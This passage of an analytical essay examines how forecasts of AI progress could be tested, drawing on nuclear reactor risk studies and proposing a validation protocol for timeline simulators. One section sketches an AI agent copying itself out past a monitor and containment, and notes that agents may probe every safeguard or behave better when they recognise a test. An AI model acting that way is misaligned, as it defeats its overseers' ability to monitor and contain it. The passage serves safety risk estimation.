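
Another approach is to test the forecaster on many different one-time questions. Pooling forecasts about events as different as coups, mergers and product launches can show whether the forecaster is well calibrated. The earlier calculation then applies with questions in place of years. An organiser would need about 73 to 121 independent events that the forecaster had rated at 1% to learn whether their true frequency was nearer 1% or 5%. A large tournament could supply that many in a year.

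This test is weak because easy questions can hide errors on hard ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to 100 events, of which 80 are practically impossible and 20 each have a 5% chance. On average one event happens, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated despite understating every real risk fivefold. To avoid this, the organiser would have to pick questions that resemble the AI disaster in the relevant ways, and so would still have to choose a reference class.

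As with seed questions, forecasting skill may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive, a limit that Sarma and colleagues also point out. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting congressional races carries over even to presidential races.

### Forecasts that only survivors can score

Forecasts of human extinction have a further problem, which is that nobody can score them if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is q, reports p, and will receive a Brier score only if people survive. The expected penalty is

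(1 − q) × p²,

which is smallest at p = 0 whatever q is. A rule that normally rewards honesty therefore rewards denying the risk. Bets have the same flaw, since a winner who bet on extinction could not collect.

What people should learn from having survived is less clear. At a yearly extinction risk of 5%, humanity has an 8% chance of lasting 50 years, and at 1% it has a 61% chance. In both cases, any survivors would look back on 50 years without extinction. One view is that they can learn nothing about the risk from this record, because they could not have observed any other. The opposing view is that their survival is evidence for the lower risk, because they might not have survived, and survival is about 8 times as likely at 1% as at 5% (0.61 / 0.08).

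The second view seems better for a forecast made at the start of the period by someone already alive, who might well not have survived it. Even so, the evidence can only support lower forecasts, because the event that would support higher ones would leave nobody to record it. Over time, the record will increasingly favor a forecaster who says 1% over one who correctly says 5%.

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by scoring predictions of smaller accidents and near misses, much as they can use leading indicators in place of milestones that have not yet been reached. Nuclear engineers have been doing this for decades.

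### Nuclear reactors

When the United States began building nuclear power stations, nobody had accident statistics, and early attempts to estimate the risk went badly. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that some experts consulted for a 1957 government study refused to estimate the probability of a major accident because they considered it unknowable. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Officials attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, in which several parts fail for the same reason, such as two pumps that the same technician has maintained incorrectly.

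The first full-scale risk analysis, WASH-1400, came out in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of more than 50 people, who worked on it for over three years. They used event trees, which start from a fault and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. They then used fault trees to break each system down into the parts whose failure would disable it.

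For example, suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power before the core is damaged. If the generators fail independently, the yearly risk of core damage from this sequence is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2 in a million.

If 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance that both fail rises from 0.04% to about 0.14%, and the risk rises to about 7 in a million. Assuming that the generators fail independently would understate the risk more than threefold. Engineers can count power losses and generator failures at many plants, but the figure for the operators may have to come from judgment. The NRC used formal procedures to elicit such judgments from experts for its 1990 study of severe accidents.

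#### Near misses

Analysts can also use the same tree to treat near misses as evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how, if inspectors find that a safety pump has been broken for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk. In the example above, if one generator had been broken for six months, the chance of core damage in that time would have been 50 in a million instead of about 3 in a million.

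A fleet of reactors produces many such incidents for every accident, so analysts don't have to wait for a meltdown to learn that a risk is higher than they thought. But they get the 50 in a million by multiplying the tree's other probabilities. If the 10% for the operators is wrong, or if the tree leaves out another route to an accident, analysts won't discover the error from the near miss.

#### How good were the estimates?

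Siu and colleagues report that failure rates for individual parts, measured in service, were generally consistent with those used in earlier risk analyses. But early estimates of how often initiating faults occur were too high where they relied on expert judgment.

The structure needed more correction, including for two errors that no amount of data on pumps would have revealed. WASH-1400 gave only a cursory analysis of a serious 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and engineers developed detailed fire models later. It also considered only reactors running at full power, and a French study later showed that the risk at low power or during shutdown could be comparable.

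A review committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of WASH-1400 in 1978 but found that the study's stated uncertainty was considerably too small. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and accepted that the absolute risk figures should not be used uncritically. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant. WASH-1400 had found that small coolant losses were much more important than people had thought, so it was useful for ranking dangers even though its absolute figures were in doubt.

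WASH-1400's central estimate was about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By 2012 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,400 reactor-years, so the expected number of accidents at that rate was about 0.8. The table lists six, and the probability of at least six would be about 0.015%. The count falls to three if the three meltdowns at Fukushima are treated as one accident, because a single tsunami caused them, and the early Fermi 1 reactor is left out. The probability of at least three is about 4%.

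But Rasmussen's team had studied two American reactors, not Soviet or Japanese ones. American power reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the mid-2010s, with one such accident since the study. The estimate implies an 18% chance of that, so the accident is not very surprising. The American record therefore provides little evidence for or against the estimate, although the worldwide record is good evidence against applying it to every reactor.

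#### What carries over to AI

AI companies could use event trees to estimate the risk of accidents with their existing systems. Suppose an AI agent can copy itself to an outside computer only if a monitoring program misses the attempt, the barrier around the agent's computer fails, and staff respond too late. To estimate how likely that is, the company can test each safeguard thousands of times and treat every partial failure as a near miss.

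AI safeguards are harder to make independent of each other than a reactor's. If an AI model is monitored by a copy of itself, anything that makes one fail may make the other fail too. Unlike a pump, an AI agent may also look for weaknesses in all the safeguards at once, or behave better when it recognises a test. Failure rates go out of date sooner, because companies replace their AI models every few months, while reactors run for decades with the same basic design.

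The method is much less useful for long-range forecasts. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six judged probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Nobody has failure rates for the steps in his calculation, as they would for auseful event tree. The AI Futures Model also lacks data, because there are no past intelligence explosions from which to measure how fast AI's research taste improves. Splitting such a forecast into steps shows where people disagree, but the steps can be tested only if they are numerous, measurable and at least roughly independent.

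### When the condition fails

The August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had been unclear about this condition before. Their documentation had implied that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they had given these little thought, and some of them had assumed there would be none. It is therefore unclear how to score their older forecasts if a slowdown delays the milestone.

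Strictly speaking, the August condition failed within two days. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But discarding the forecasts for this reason would be unreasonable, because the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and even Kokotajlo's median was 15 months away. The pauses may also have made no difference if another company reaches the forecast milestone first.

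If a forecast's condition is breached only slightly, the scorer should shift the dates instead of cancelling the forecast. Suppose a forecast assumes no slowdowns, and everyone agrees that slowdowns have delayed the Automated Coder by at most three months. If it arrives in March 2028, it would otherwise have arrived between December 2027 and March 2028, and the scorer can use the probability that the forecaster gave to that period. If it still hasn't arrived by March 2028, it would not have arrived before December 2027 even without the slowdowns, and the scorer can count that as a non-arrival up to December. The scorer has to apply both rules, because counting arrivals despite a slowdown while excusing every non-arrival would favour forecasters who expected early dates.

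A long slowdown can make a forecast unscorable. If the leading companies stopped frontier training for two years from January 2027, only the months before the stop would fairly test the forecast. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, so its absence at that point would favor a rival forecast over his by a factor of at most about 1.1.

#### Closing the escape route

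The November forecasts have a looser condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which short pauses don't break. But Lifland and colleagues give no threshold for "substantial". They also want the condition to fail. In July, Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* described their proposal that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. It isn't dishonest to forecast a danger and try to prevent it, but if a modest slowdown occurs and the milestone is missed, the forecasters could blame the slowdown, and readers would struggle to tell whether they were right.

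To prevent this, forecasters could define the breach in advance, for example as the three largest AI companies using less than half their planned training compute for 90 days. Before anyone knows whether the milestone will arrive on time, someone independent should rule on whether the breach has happened.

Forecasters should also state how likely the condition is to hold. Suppose one gives a substantial slowdown a 10% chance and, if there is none, gives the Automated Coder an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If there is no slowdown and no Automated Coder, the total logarithmic penalty is

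−ln(0.9) − ln(0.2) = 1.71.

If there is a slowdown, the forecast for the Automated Coder is cancelled, but the forecaster receives a penalty of −ln(0.1) = 2.30 for having given the slowdown only a 10% chance. In this case, that penalty is larger than the one for a failed Automated Coder forecast. A forecaster who had given the slowdown a 50% chance would receive a penalty of only 0.69, so anyone who expects to use a slowdown as an excuse has to give it a higher probability beforehand.

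#### A condition is not a cause

Even a well-tested conditional forecast can mislead a government that is deciding whether to bring the condition about. Suppose half of all futures contain alarming evidence about AI and half don't, with these invented probabilities:

| | Alarming evidence | No alarming evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments impose a pause | 80% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 10% | 1% |
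| Catastrophe if they don't | 20% | 2% |

A pause halves the risk in both columns. But across all the futures, catastrophe follows 9% of pauses and 5% of decisions not to pause, because governments mostly pause when the danger is already high. A forecaster could report both percentages correctly, earn an excellent score and still leave readers thinking that pauses cause catastrophes. To guide policy, the forecaster would have to estimate the effect of a pause in otherwise similar circumstances, and nobody can observe the same future with and without one.

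### Forecasts that change what happens

In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He revised the pace to every two years in 1975, and the trend, known as Moore's law, continued for decades. According to Sarma and colleagues, the semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around it. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies expected to fall behind if they did not keep to it.

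The success of Moore's law is hard to interpret because the chip industry adopted it as a plan. The industry met a demanding shared target for a long time, but the same extrapolation might not have worked if nobody had been aiming for it. Forecasts of rapid AI progress could also help bring about the progress they predict if they attract money and researchers to the field.

A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found in experiments that election forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and lowered turnout. If supporters of the favourite stay at home because the race looks won, the favourite becomes less likely to win.

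A warning is often meant to prevent the outcome it describes. WASH-1400 identified the loss of all electric power as an important danger, and the NRC introduced a rule to deal with it in 1988. Siu and colleagues report that estimated core damage frequencies at American plants have generally fallen, and that operators made some of their improvements because of risk analyses. A low number of accidents since WASH-1400 therefore doesn't prove that its estimates were too high.

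#### Can a published forecast allow for its own effect?

A forecast can sometimes be accurate even when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and people take more precautions the higher the published probability p, so that the actual chance becomes 0.8 − 0.6p. A forecaster who publishes 80% reduces the chance to 32% and looks badly wrong. One who publishes 50% reduces it to 0.8 − 0.3, which is 50%, so the forecast is correct. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecaster can always find a figure that stays correct after publication if voters' reactions change continuously with the forecast.

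Governments may react to forecasts less smoothly. Suppose a government imposes a pause whenever the published probability is at least 50%, and the disaster has an 80% chance without a pause and a 10% chance with one. The chance is then 80% if the forecaster publishes a figure below 50% and 10% otherwise, so no published figure is correct. The forecaster can still publish both conditional probabilities, but only the one whose condition occurs will be tested.

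A forecaster can avoid the problem by depositing a simulator's output with a third party and revealing it after the outcome. But a sealed warning can't help anyone prepare, so sealing is better suited to a sample of near-term forecasts made mainly to test the simulator.

#### Huang's objection

Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, thinks that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is itself harmful. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a Reboot interview about the AI 2027 scenario, she argues that a detailed story by forecasters with impressive credentials makes one future look inevitable. Readers then feel that the future happens to them, when they could help decide it. She would have preferred an explanation of what drives AI progress and where people could change its direction.

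According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but did not expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and thought people would understand these better once they saw where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang found this reasonable, but suspected that Kokotajlo underrated his influence and asked why the authors could not have published the recommendations with the scenario. The recommendations came out in July 2026, more than a year after the scenario.

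The AI Futures Project argued in reply to another critic that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, and the same argument applies here. For example, law school costs a lot up front and pays off over a whole career, so it makes less sense if AGI is coming soon. Someone who refuses to forecast AGI still has to decide whether to enrol, and will be relying on an unstated guess.

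This is a good answer to the claim that nobody should forecast AI, but not to the complaint about presentation. A prospective law student needs a range of dates and some idea of what could change them, which a single vivid story doesn't provide. Huang accepts that forecasting can be useful for narrow, well-defined outcomes, which are also the ones people can score. A simulator could meet more of her objection by showing how its dates change if governments or companies act differently. But governments and companies will follow only one of those paths, so the forecasts for the others will remain untested.

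## What a validation programme would require

People can already test simulators on narrow, well-defined outcomes, but hardly anyone does so systematically. In a 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that single authors or small teams had built most of the influential models of AI timelines. Independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions, as researchers would in climate science. The AI 2027 timelines model fits this description. Two outside critics found serious faults in it, but only after many people had read the forecast.

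Sarma and colleagues want permanent, independent stress-testing of such models. Reviewers would rebuild the leading models, develop rivals with different structures and list everyone's assumptions side by side. "Red teams" would look for plausible futures in which a forecast fails. The reviewers should not depend on the organisations whose futures they are predicting, and they should work in several kinds of institution, so that reviewing continues if one loses interest. Sarma and colleagues also propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away.

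GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the RAND report's text from the lead researcher's outlines, and the team reviewed and corrected the drafts. Some drafts cited papers that did not exist or overstated the certainty of a source's claims, so each co-author checked every reference before publication. The team did not search the literature systematically, so its finding that replication is rare depends on how well its members know the field. Using these models is also in tension with the call for independence, because the forecasts are partly about the futures of the companies that made them.

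Sarma and colleagues say who should review a simulator, but not what it would have to do to pass. A programme that settles this could have seven steps.

### The protocol

#### 1. Name the quantity, the time range and the use

The company that wants to know how long the tasks in next year's tests should be writes down the quantity (the longest 80% time horizon that METR has measured for any public model, on a named edition of its tasks), the time range (12 months) and the accuracy it needs (within a factor of two). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of two means the forecast is 3.6 months early or late. The company should also check the quantity against Hodges and Dewar's conditions, because it can't score a forecast of something that can't be measured.

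Without this step, a modeller can predict one quantity wrongly and claim success on another that sounds similar. According to figures Naam compiled from OpenAI and Google, a time horizon that was right for METR's tasks could be more than 30 times too long for the companies' own research tasks.

#### 2. Freeze a version and publish it

The modeller publishes the equations, code and data, along with every judged input, who judged it and why. From then on, nobody changes that version. This stops modellers from adjusting a forecast as events unfold and then taking credit for the adjusted one.

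A frozen version can still take in new data if it includes a rule for doing so. For example, if the rule sets the doubling time to its average over the latest 24 months, someone can enter new measurements every quarter and publish new forecasts without making new judgments, so the version stays the same. By contrast, Kokotajlo created a new version when he cut his estimate of the doubling time after seeing new results. Lifland and colleagues created another in November 2026, when they read METR's report and then decided which runs to discard. If they had written a rule in August for discarding runs, the November forecasts could have counted towards the August version's record.

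Modellers can revise their public forecasts as often as they like, provided somebody keeps running the old versions. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned quarterly updates in 2026, and each update could include a new run of every earlier version.

#### 3. Register many forecasts

The modeller deposits the version's forecasts with a third party before any outcomes are known, so that people can't remember only the forecasts that came true. A reasonable set would cover a dozen quantities at 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The quantities should be of different kinds, because related forecasts add little to the effective sample size.

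Much of the question-writing is already done. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited the public to forecast benchmark scores, revenues, coding uplift and public opinion for that year, and anyone with a simulator could run it on a similar list for 2027. A small contest can also be informative. Sarma and colleagues describe one in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress most in the first year and still underestimated it in the second, while machine learning researchers improved.

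A validation programme would need benchmarks on which leading models still score well below the maximum. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s. A simulator that predicted a halt in AI progress would have looked accurate on MMLU, even though AI was still improving at other things.

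#### 4. Name the baselines

Choosing the baseline afterwards would let a modeller pick a weak one. A simulator should have to beat both a trend line and simpler simulators, such as Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR. If the AI Futures Model can't beat Kwa's model on the quantities that both forecast, its extra detail has not made it more accurate.

Google launched Google Flu Trends around 2007 to anticipate flu from people's searches and withdrew it around 2015, according to Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*. Although the model was well funded, it had picked up chance correlations between flu and unrelated search terms, and a model with two parameters anticipated outbreaks better.

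Human forecasts can also serve as baselines. Someone could register Todd's rule of thumb that whatever company leaders expect within six months takes six to 18 months, with a central estimate of 12. A simulator that can't beat this rule adds little to what readers could work out from interviews with chief executives.

#### 5. Fix the rules for resolution, conditions and failure

Resolution rules define exactly what counts as the outcome. For instance, they have to specify which version of an AI model counts, because Meta once entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking and released a different one. They also have to cover what happens if METR replaces its tasks. If the modeller decides such things afterwards, including whether a slowdown was large enough to cancel a conditional forecast, close calls will tend to go the modeller's way.

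A failure rule states which result would discredit the version. For example, the modeller could name five central outputs and agree that the version fails if any of them lands where it gave less than a 1% chance. A perfectly calibrated version would then fail at most 5% of the time (5 × 1%), however correlated the outputs are. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model gave METR's later estimate a chance of "less than 4%", so this miss would have failed it only if the exact figure was below 1%. Because no rule was in place, its makers and critics had to argue afterwards about how bad the miss was.

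#### 6. Have outsiders rebuild the code and resolve the questions

A validation programme would require an outside team to write its own program from the simulator's written description and compare its results with the original's. Rerunning the original code would only repeat mistakes like the wrong research multiplier in the AI 2027 code. A programmer working from the intended formula would have found that error before publication.

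A second group decides what happened, preferably without knowing which forecasts each decision favours. Its members should be independent of the AI companies. OpenAI, for example, paid for the development of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

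Some of the most important outcomes are company secrets. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's November report because, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, it was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. Evidence of a large speedup is therefore especially likely to stay secret. If resolvers cancelled every question whose answer a company withheld, the remaining questions could favour simulators that predicted slow progress.

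To avoid this, a company could agree beforehand to let resolvers see the data in confidence and publish only the answer. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, which might make this possible. But METR still depends on the company's cooperation, and Mother Jones contrasts it with bank examiners, whose independence is much stricter.

#### 7. Score the version, then keep, revise or retire it

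The scorers publish every result, including the baselines', and calculate overall grades using weights fixed in advance. Weights chosen later can hide a failure, such as the low score for research speedup that Second Thoughts found within AI 2027's overall grade.

If a version fails, its team either retires it or revises it and releases the revision under a new name with no track record. The failed version stays on the public list, because otherwise a team could release many versions and advertise only the luckiest. If three teams each released four versions with no skill, and each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%.

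### A scale of status

Rating validation on a scale would show how much has been established about a simulator, which the single label "validated" would not. The simulator's makers could then claim as much as the evidence supports.

| Status | Evidence needed | What its holder may say |
|---|---|---|
| Unvalidated | A public description | "This is what follows from our assumptions." |
| Code verified | Outsiders rebuild the program and get the same results, including at extreme settings | "The program does what its description says." |
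| Agrees with held-back past data | A fixed version meets a preset error limit on past data that played no part in building it, at several cutoff dates | "This version fits past data that we did not use to build it, though we knew what had happened." |
| Skilled at one year | Registered forecasts from several starting dates beat the named baselines | "From 2027 to 2028, this version forecast time horizons one year ahead better than a trend line did." |
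| Skilled at several years | The same, at every range up to the longest one claimed | "It has also beaten the trend line at two and three years." |
| Skilled across a change of trend | The version forecasts in advance which trends will bend, and beats the baselines before and after they do | "This version forecast the change in growth before it happened." |

Each status applies to one version of a simulator and one quantity. A good record on time horizons doesn't carry over to revenue, let alone to superintelligence. The test on past data is optional, because success on registered forecasts is stronger evidence.

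A simulator can be skilled without being valid for a particular use. Suppose a trend line's forecast of next year's time horizon is typically wrong by a factor of four, and a simulator's by a factor of three. The simulator is skilled, but the company that needs a forecast within a factor of two shouldn't rely on it. The simulator's makers may call it valid for that use only if it also meets the accuracy requirement from the first step.

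The last status requires more than one correct prediction, because someone who always predicts acceleration will be right whenever growth speeds up. A better test uses several trends, only some of which change course. If three of six independent trends change course, someone who picks three at random has a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the right ones.

### Two current tools on the scale

The AI Futures Model of November 2026 is unvalidated. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly because they considered the topic urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Someone outside the team would have to rebuild the model before its code could count as verified. It can't be said to agree with held-back data, because the team used past time horizons to choose one parameter and METR's estimates to choose which runs to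 keep. In early December this version was less than a month old, so it had no one-year track record.

A good record of predictions about AI research would not validate the model's dates for AI that can do all white-collar work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and provides no evidence about the next step. The model assumes that the delay before that step will be short, but this assumption is untested. People who expect a long delay often argue that AI will still need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect, though this doesn't show that the delay will be long.

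The simulator's makers can honestly say that their equations and judgment-based inputs, together with METR's estimates, imply a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but not that a validated model predicts one. They can also say that they personally expect one, which is a forecast by people with their own forecasting record.

A small web app for the three-parameter uplift model is close to being code verified. Visitors set the inputs, and the app returns a date. Lifland and colleagues call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from informal instructions. With Kokotajlo's inputs it gives May 2028, the same as the calculation by hand. To complete the check, someone would have to try other inputs, including ones that break the formula, such as a present uplift of exactly 1x, which causes a division by zero.

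The app can't be validated any further while its sliders are free to move. One visitor can get 2027 and another 2030, and whichever date turns out right, somebody can say that the app predicted it. A saved group of settings with a date attached would be a version that people could score, and they could score it better if it returned a probability distribution instead of a single date.

### What an unvalidated simulator can do

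#### Exposing assumptions and ranking inputs

Building a simulator requires writing down assumptions that might otherwise be left unstated. For example, critics could dispute the 10% reduction per doubling in the AI 2027 model because it was in the code.

A simulator can also show which input is most worth measuring better. In the small version of the uplift model, the arrival dates of the nine equally likely futures have a standard deviation of about 11 months. Learning the present uplift exactly would reduce this to about 7 months on average, compared with about 9 for the doubling time. Someone who can afford only one study should therefore measure present uplift. This conclusion depends on the model's equations, but if it is wrong, the only harm is commissioning the less useful of the two studies.

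The AI Futures Model's developers have already used it in this way. They gave its sensitivity to the shape of the time-horizon trend as one reason for adding other methods in August.

#### Scenarios for planning

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners ask whether an attack is plausible, how much damage it would do and whether anyone is ready for it, without waiting for everyone to agree on how likely it is. A simulator can supply such scenarios even if it has no record of accurate forecasts.

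Readers cannot infer an event's probability from the number of scenarios that contain it. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, though it said these futures were not unlikely. It also discarded an AI arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. A planner who considers that future realistic should put it back before testing a policy.

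#### Testing a policy across many futures

Suppose a government wants a team of inspectors in place when the Automated Coder arrives. In the nine futures, it arrives between 9 and 46 months after August 2026.

| Plan, starting in August 2026 | Futures in which it works |
|---|---|
| Permanent inspectorate, ready after 24 months | 3 of 9 |
| Emergency team, ready after 12 months, funded until month 36 | 7 of 9 |
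| Emergency team, ready after 9 months, with renewable funding | 9 of 9 |

The second plan fails in the fastest future because the team isn't ready, and in the slowest because its money has run out. The government can fix both problems without deciding which future is most likely. thezvi similarly argues that a plan for superintelligence is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

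The nine futures are illustrations, so seven in nine isn't a probability of success. The government should also add futures that the equations rule out, such as one in which uplift levels off at 15x and the Automated Coder never arrives. In that future, it would be paying inspectors to wait for the Automated Coder, and would have to decide how many years of waiting it could accept.

#### Is accuracy the wrong test?

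Derbyshire and colleagues, who help edit the journal *Futures*, argue that prediction should not be a model's main purpose, because people use models to change what happens. During the coronavirus pandemic, governments used projections of rapid spread to justify quarantines, which stopped the projections from coming true. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy is the wrong measure for a model meant to change the future.

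This is right for scenarios that help people compare options, but it doesn't excuse a model whose date is itself the reason for acting. Lifland and colleagues argue that a pause is incredibly urgent if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, so it matters a great deal whether 2027 is right. The quarantine projections also contained a claim that could be false, namely that the virus would spread quickly if nobody intervened.

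### Readers who take the numbers as predictions

Critics can reply that these distinctions don't matter if readers ignore them. People who see a simulator print "May 2028" will believe that something will happen then, regardless of any caveats.

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 in November 2025, "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that news articles about its new forecasts contained substantial errors. It also changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion. Kokotajlo's settings gave earlier dates, so the choice of default affected which dates a casual visitor would see.

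Readers were not entirely to blame, because the AI 2027 website says its goal is "predictive accuracy" and the scenario has a year in its name.

The best reply is the one to Huang: without published numbers, people would rely on unstated guesses, which nobody can check. But that doesn't excuse careless presentation, and a disclaimer on another page is clearly not enough. Modellers should assume that many people will see only one chart or one sentence, which suggests some rules:

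- Put the status and the condition next to the date, inside the image if there is one. For example: "Unvalidated model. Assumes no deliberate slowdown."
- Open an interactive tool on several forecasters' results, not on one person's settings.
- Give a range before a median, and leave out the month when the range covers years.
- Mark which inputs are measurements and which are judgments, and show how far the date moves when the most important judgment changes.
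- Say what the equations leave out. Derbyshire and colleagues warn that a carefully estimated range can make its upper limit look harder to exceed than it is.
- Don't name a scenario after a year.

### If major change comes within a few years

The obvious complaint about this programme is that it's too slow. If a modeller froze a version in January 2027 and registered one-year forecasts every quarter, the first four sets of results would not be complete until October 2028, but the November forecasts put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Sarma and colleagues concede that most of their research agenda will not matter if the shortest timelines are right.

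The complaint is correct about the higher grades. No simulator can have a one-year record in time to inform a decision about pausing AI development in early 2027, so governments will have to make that decision on other evidence.

But bad versions can fail quickly. Cotra made forecasts for 2026 in January and, about ten months before they were due, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that those about software engineering were much too conservative. The August version of the AI Futures Model had problems in under three months. If a well-calibrated version registers six independent forecasts for its first quarter, each with an 80% range, it has only a 1.7% chance of missing four or more. Missing that many would therefore be a good reason to distrust a version's one-year forecasts too, but getting all six right would be little evidence of how it will do over a year.

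A programme designed for short timelines would therefore focus mostly on monthly and quarterly outcomes. Sarma and colleagues expect forecasting under such conditions to look more like quantitative finance, with many models using frequent data on spending, test results and companies' internal use of AI. The programme could have outsiders rebuild the code, and could test policies across many futures, without waiting for any outcomes.

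Time may not be short. Even the November forecasts leave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will not arrive before 2028. If it does not, governments will still be arguing about AI timelines in 2028, and they will have a one-year forecasting record to consult only if somebody starts registering forecasts now.
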